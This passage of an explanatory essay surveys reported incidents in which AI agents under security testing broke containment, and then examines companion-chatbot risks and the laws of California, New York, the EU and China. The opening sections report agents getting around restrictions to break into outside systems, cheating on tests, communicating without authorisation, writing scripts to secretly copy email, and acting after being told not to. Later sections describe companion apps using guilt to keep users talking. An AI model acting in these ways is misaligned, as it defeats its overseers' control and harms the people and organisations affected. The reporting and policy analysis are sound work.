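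OpenAI found that attempts to cheat on the test were a main cause. One agent's written reasoning described the intrusion as "arguably unauthorized", but the agents continued. A model can therefore produce a correct statement of a rule and still break it. OpenAI also thinks the unauthorised communication began because the agents generalised from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

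Other developers also reported incidents. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It later disclosed a fourth case, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Tom's Guide describes similar incidents at Google and Meta, and the American broadcaster KRDO reports on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

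| Whose models | How they reached the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents got around the restrictions | They broke into Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's systems |
| Anthropic | A mistake in the test setup, in the first three cases | They entered three organisations' systems |
| Google | A mistake in the test setup | They entered three companies' systems |
| Meta | A mistake in the test setup | A model changed another company's internal systems |
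| Anthropic and OpenAI, in UK government tests | Testers gave them access | They took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |

These agents were carrying out assigned tasks in security tests, not chatting with people for company. The institute found no evidence that its 10 cases had caused real-world harm.

The rates also vary widely with the conditions. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* reports that Anthropic had run 141,006 security evaluations. If each of the first three incidents involved a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000, compared with about one in 12 in the British tests. Anthropic's models were supposed to have no internet access, so most runs probably gave them no opportunity to attack anyone outside. The lower rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often they would do so with access.

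Anthropic also took until July to discover breaches that went back to April. It found them by reviewing its records after OpenAI's disclosure. A customer who saw only a polite final answer would have been less likely to notice them.

### Reports since October

*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), an article on the small site Auton AI News, reports that Anthropic disclosed more cases on October 9. In one, agents sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. In another, agents submitted a federal form after being told not to. The account is second-hand, but it suggests that agents can cause harm without sophisticated hacking.

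According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour was a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

*These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, describes a case reported by Reuters involving Muse, Meta's consumer agent. Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer a private message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The employee did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. Meta called such cases isolated and attributed several worrying reports to hallucinations, in which the model makes things up.

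California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and the company's safety practices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the state's figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI's own reports to the attorney general, and does not mean 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI replies that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

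### Ordinary accidents

Many accidents with agents happen without an attacker or any attempt to cheat. HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト* summarises a study in which researchers at Texas A&M University built 108 tests from reported accidents. They reproduced the original harm in 96 of the tests, sometimes only after using older or weaker models or adjusting the test.

Sixty-two of the tests had no attacker. The agents were doing what someone had asked and failed to notice an ordinary trap, such as a payment in the wrong unit or a test that used a company's live database. Most of the harm still occurred when the instructions repeated a rule such as "do not change anything". An agent can politely accept such a rule and then change a file it has mistaken for a copy.

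### Reasons for less alarm

ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* argues that people have read too much into these incidents. On this view, the agents had no will and were following their instructions in badly configured tests, so the lesson is to check the configuration. But an agent can delete a database without having a will. Bad configuration explains the mistakes in the Anthropic, Google and Meta tests well, but it explains OpenAI's case less well, because those agents worked around the restrictions.

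The test conditions were also unusual. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what they could do. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). This is a good reason not to expect a customer's Claude to break into companies, but safeguards against hacking may not catch ordinary accidents, such as a payment in the wrong unit.

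Most everyday use is far less risky than a security test. Someone who asks for a poem or a recipe gives the model little chance to do damage, and can ignore a bad answer. Even in the Texas A&M tests, which recreated the circumstances of past accidents, the five main current models repeated the mistakes at most about 30% of the time.

Politeness is also some evidence of safety training, since developers often train models to be courteous and to refuse dangerous requests together. But the evidence is weak because almost every commercial chatbot is polite. Suppose 99% of replies from well-trained models are polite, compared with 90% from badly trained ones. One polite reply then multiplies the odds that a model is well trained by only 1.1, while one rude reply divides them by 10. A user can therefore reasonably treat Sydney's threats as a warning without assuming that a polite chatbot is safe.

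Too much fear can also do harm. A man with poor eyesight might keep missing deadlines because he refuses an agent that could read his post and fill in forms. Restrictions can also hinder people responding to an attack. Gallagher and colleagues report that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in and repair the damage, because it could not rely on an American one.

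## Whether notices, design limits and laws correct the impression

Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot may wrongly believe that a person is typing, that the program has feelings, that its agreement shows she is right, or that it is safe because it has always been kind. A notice that she is talking to an AI corrects only the first of these beliefs. To address the others, companies can change how a chatbot writes, what it remembers and how long it talks. Some governments now require such changes, mostly for children.

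### Notices for people who already know

A notice can have a large effect on people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls made by human staff or a chatbot to about 6,200 customers of a financial company. The chatbot sold about as much as experienced staff when customers did not know what it was, but its sales fell by almost 80% when it identified itself at the start of the call.

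Those customers had no reason to expect a machine, whereas someone who downloads Replika has chosen one. Many of the teenagers whose posts Namvarpour and colleagues analysed also knew the companion was artificial, but still felt guilt or grief. If users are making believe, as Roberts argues, a reminder should change little for them.

People can also be influenced by a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. An AI label did not make advice less influential in the experiments on quarrels, and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on which books people chose. Anthis and colleagues cite evaluations in which boilerplate disclaimers often had little effect in real use. None of these studies gave users who were attached to a chatbot the same reminder for months, so they are only indirect evidence about the notices that lawmakers now require.

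The wording of a notice also matters. A user who believes that her companion is a new kind of conscious being can accept the statement "You are not communicating with a human" and still hold that belief. A notice about whether the chatbot has feelings, or why it agrees so readily, would address her belief more directly.

### Whether reminders can hurt

Mandatory reminders that a chatbot is not human could harm some of the people they are meant to protect, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued. People may confide in a chatbot precisely because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip. If they are also isolated, a reminder may make them notice that nobody else is listening. For example, a banner might tell a widower writing about his wife late at night that he is not talking to a person, which he already knows, without offering him anyone else to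 talk to.

This argument is about what could happen, and it needs to be tested. Researchers could randomly assign users of a companion app to receive ordinary reminders, reminders that suggest contacting a friend, or no reminders, then compare their distress, hours of use and time with other people after several months. They would also need to record what people were discussing when each reminder appeared, because a reminder that does harm in one conversation might be harmless in a chat about football.

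A reminder every three hours would interrupt few conversations. A woman who talks with her companion chatbot for two hours every evening would see one notice each evening, at the start, and would probably stop reading it within weeks. Only people who talk for three hours without stopping would see a second notice. They are more likely than most users to be strongly attached to the chatbot or to have little other company, so the reminder would mostly interrupt the people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

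### Less human-like chatbots

Developers can instead remove language that encourages mistaken beliefs about the chatbot. A chatbot can express sympathy ("That sounds like a hard week") without claiming to have missed the user. Leaving out such claims addresses the belief that the chatbot has feelings, and perhaps the belief that it has a special bond with the user.

The four-week British trial is the best test so far, because the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth directly. Users of the cooler versions were less sad about the conversations ending and less likely to think AI was conscious, but their emotional health was no better. Cooler language may therefore correct a belief or weaken an attachment without improving emotional health. The participants were ordinary adults, though, and the benefit could be larger for people at risk of dependence or delusions.

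Stopping chatbots from claiming to have feelings also leaves most sycophancy in place. A chatbot can say "You did what's right for you" without claiming to be human, and approval seems to influence people just as much in a neutral tone.

### Goodbyes and breaks

Companion apps can make it harder to leave a conversation. De Freitas and his colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps and found that more than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. Some replies made the user feel guilty, while others hinted at something she would miss. Flourish, a well-being app, used none, so a company can build a companion without these tactics. In experiments, the tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, so long conversations do not necessarily mean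 that users are satisfied.

OpenAI added break prompts to ChatGPT in August 2025 to ask users in long sessions whether it was a good time to stop. The prompts may help someone who has lost track of time, but probably not someone who is avoiding an empty flat and knows how long she has been talking. Companies could easily test them by showing them to a random half of users, and the results would be more useful if they covered sleep and mood as well as minutes of use.

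Strict time limits have a discouraging precedent. In 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues later analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. Their data covered players of all ages, so a fall among children could have gone unnoticed. Children could also have got around the limit by borrowing an adult's account, just as a teenager with a time limit on one chatbot can open another.

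Stopping may itself be difficult. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, asked 102 Australian adults who already used companion apps to talk with role-play characters for a week and then stop for a week. They rebuilt popular Character.AI characters on their own platform and measured participants' depression at the start and after each week. People with few problems at the start stayed fairly stable. The more depressed, lonely or socially anxious groups felt better while using the characters, but their moods fluctuated more, and in some cases their depression worsened after they stopped.

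The study had no comparison group of people who kept talking to the chatbot or never started, so the worsening could have come from the conversations, their sudden end or something unrelated. It also excluded people with serious mental health conditions. Still, it gives companies a reason to reduce access gradually and to check on users after a break as well as during conversations.

### Memory and role-play

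Memory makes a chatbot seem to know the user, and it can carry a false belief from one conversation into the next. A chatbot whose memory was erased each night would be harder to become attached to. The accountant would have to explain his list of number plates again each morning, though he might do that by pasting it in.

Forgetting also has risks. If a girl mentions suicide on Monday and asks on Tuesday which medicines are in the bathroom cabinet, a system can detect the danger in the second message only if it has kept the first. OpenAI keeps temporary safety notes for this purpose. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users control the memory and take it elsewhere, and giving them practical and emotional support for leaving. That would help a user who fears losing a shared history, but would do little to weaken the attachment.

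Limits on role-play carry a similar risk if a company imposes them on existing relationships, as Replika did when it removed erotic role-play in 2023. Users who join after such a change never form the expectations that it would break.

### Referral to human help

Crisis referrals address the belief that a chatbot is all the help a person needs. Laws can easily require them, but their effect is hard to evaluate. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to sources of help before his death, so a referral cannot be judged only by whether a hotline number appeared. From July 2027, companion chatbot companies in California must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. A rise could mean that more users were in distress or that detection had improved, and the count does not measure whether users called.

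### Age checks and Character.AI's restriction

Age checks identify young users so that a company can give them a different product or none, but they do not correct anyone's impression of a chatbot. Software that estimates age can also miss many minors and wrongly flag many adults. Suppose an app has 10 million users, of whom 1 million are under 18, and its software identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It will miss 100,000 minors and treat 450,000 adults as children, and those adults will be a third of all the users it flags.

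An adult can correct such an error by showing identification, but may not want to show it to a service they have told their secrets. Some users of companion chatbots give false names to protect themselves, and an identity check would remove that protection.

In November 2025, Character.AI imposed one of the strictest limits of any large companion chatbot company. It first reduced the time under-18s could spend in open-ended chats, then barred them from those chats altogether and offered interactive stories and other creative tools instead. The ban addresses attachment by ending the relationship, which leaves teenagers who relied on a character to find something else. There is little public evidence on whether they turned to friends, gave a false age or moved to another chatbot. A company could learn more by surveying those who left, although they are the hardest to reach.

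Deng and colleagues argue that age alone should not determine who is protected, because vulnerable adults in their study also had unstable moods. They propose safeguards that adapt to a user's emotional state. A company would have to monitor that state closely, so users would give up some privacy in exchange for protection.

### California

The governor signed California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant could meet that definition, but customer service bots are exempt.

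A company must tell an adult that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Most Replika users would not make that mistake, so this duty may rarely apply to companion apps. The company must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

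SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, replaces the rules for minors. The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company to either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, publicly supported the bill.

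By default, children can talk to the chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and it cannot send notifications to call them back. It also cannot keep a lasting memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. A child who keeps to the two-hour limit would never have reached SB 243's three-hour reminder. The new law instead calls for periodic notices in language a child can understand.

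Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, flattering a child excessively, encouraging emotional reliance or discouraging breaks. The rule against discouraging breaks covers many of the appeals chatbots make to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. Together, these rules address the ways a chatbot creates a mistaken impression more directly than any notice does.

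According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties begin on July 1. The act does not delay the clause that deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. As written, it will therefore leave California without either the old reminders for children or most of the new protections for six months. The crisis procedure for all users continues throughout.

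### New York

New York's first AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*. It covers adults as well as children. Under New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a company must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. The provision does not specify whether a ten-minute break restarts the three hours. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, the company must also detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service.

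The second law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors. These include flattery, emotional appeals, encouragement to keep the conversations secret, and output suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user. A company cannot simply accept a user's word that she is an adult. It must offer more than one way to check a user's age, including one that either requires no government identification or keeps her anonymous to the company.

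The law exempts tools offered only for purposes such as customer service, research or a business's internal work, but it covers nearly any other generative AI system that holds a conversation, even one not marketed as a companion. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) therefore advises digital health companies to check whether their tools are covered. The law would not cover a copy of ELIZA, the 1966 program, even if teenagers used it, because ELIZA is not generative AI.

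One of the 12 rules bars a chatbot from using anything a minor told it about her health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The rule limits the shared history that strengthens attachment, but it has no exception for safety. Read literally, it would mean that if a girl mentioned suicide on Monday and asked about medicines on Tuesday, the chatbot couldn't use the first message to interpret the second. California's law avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of lasting memory. New York's attorney general can issue regulations that might clarify this.

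### The European Union and China

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users learn, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. A chatbot that poses as a human on a dating site would need a notice, while an app advertised as an AI girlfriend might not. Article 50 contains no rules on breaks, crises or dependence. Another part of the Act bans some harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age, but only in serious cases.

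China's rules on human-like interaction services came into force on July 15, 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China had published a draft in December 2025, which shows the regulator's approach, though the final wording may differ. The draft treated dependence as a problem for users of all ages. It barred companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact or encourage addiction, and required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companies also had to make it easy to leave a companion service and not obstruct anyone who tried. If a user clearly said they intended to commit suicide, a staff member had to take over the conversation.

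That last duty is far more demanding than showing a hotline number, and someone in danger might be glad of it. It also requires the company to be ready to read a private conversation at any moment, and many users confide in a chatbot because they don't want another person to know what they say.

| | California | New York | EU, Article 50 | China, 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Adults: only if they could think it human. Children: periodic, from July 2027 | All users, at the start and every three hours | At first contact, unless obvious | At first use, at login and on signs of dependence |
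| Crisis response | Prevention procedure and referral | Detection and referral | None | Staff take over the conversation |
| Minors | Time, memory and content limits from July 2027 | Ban on 12 kinds of feature from January 2027 | No separate rules | Special mode and guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Dependence in adults | No specific limits | Reminders only | None | Pause reminders, easy exit and limits on design goals |

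The required notices don't have to tell adults that training tends to make chatbots agreeable, that the company may be able to read what they type, or that the same product might act on their email or bank account. Someone who thinks their chatbot is harmless could therefore read every notice and find no reason to change their mind. None of the four regimes requires a company to show that adults are better off after months of use.

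### Objections to the rules

Adults who value a companion chatbot can reasonably object that they understand what it is and have chosen it. Few readers would want a novel to remind them every 50 pages that its characters are invented. This is a good argument against repeated notices for adults, but a weaker one against banning chatbots from urging users to stay when they say goodbye. Such a ban would keep the relationship intact and make it easier to end a conversation for the evening.

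Developers mainly object to vague wording. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes the industry group Tech:NYC, which criticised the law's "vague language" and warned against cutting children off from learning tools. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, similarly asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

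Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that his dog has died and asks how to bury it. If the chatbot asks how he is feeling, that might count as an unsolicited question about his emotions, which New York's law prohibits, although most people would think it unkind not to ask. A chatbot that tutors a student in maths might also seem to have a professional relationship with the student. Cautious companies may respond by blocking minors altogether.

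In 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He wrote in his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), that the bill might unintentionally ban the products for minors, who need to learn to use AI safely. A company would also have had difficulty meeting the standard, because even a very long record without failures only puts an upper limit on how often a model fails.

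Other critics think the rules are too weak. The committee was considering a bill that would require companies to prevent sexually explicit exchanges with minors, not just take reasonable measures against them. Supporters argued that chatbots built to maximise engagement needed firmer limits. TechNet and other industry groups replied that it was too early to know how SB 243 worked in practice. That was a fair point in January 2026, when the law was less than two weeks old, but it will become less persuasive as companies begin to report results.

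Independent audits could provide better evidence. Adam's Law requires auditors to describe how a company tested whether its protections for children work. But the first audits are not due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers the makers of many companion apps, which are the products most deliberately designed to encourage attachment.

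The federal government may also challenge the state laws. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, an executive order directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to contest state AI laws, partly on free speech grounds. New York's ban on chatbots offering minors personal opinions seems more open to a free speech challenge than a limit on session length, because it restricts what a chatbot may tell them.
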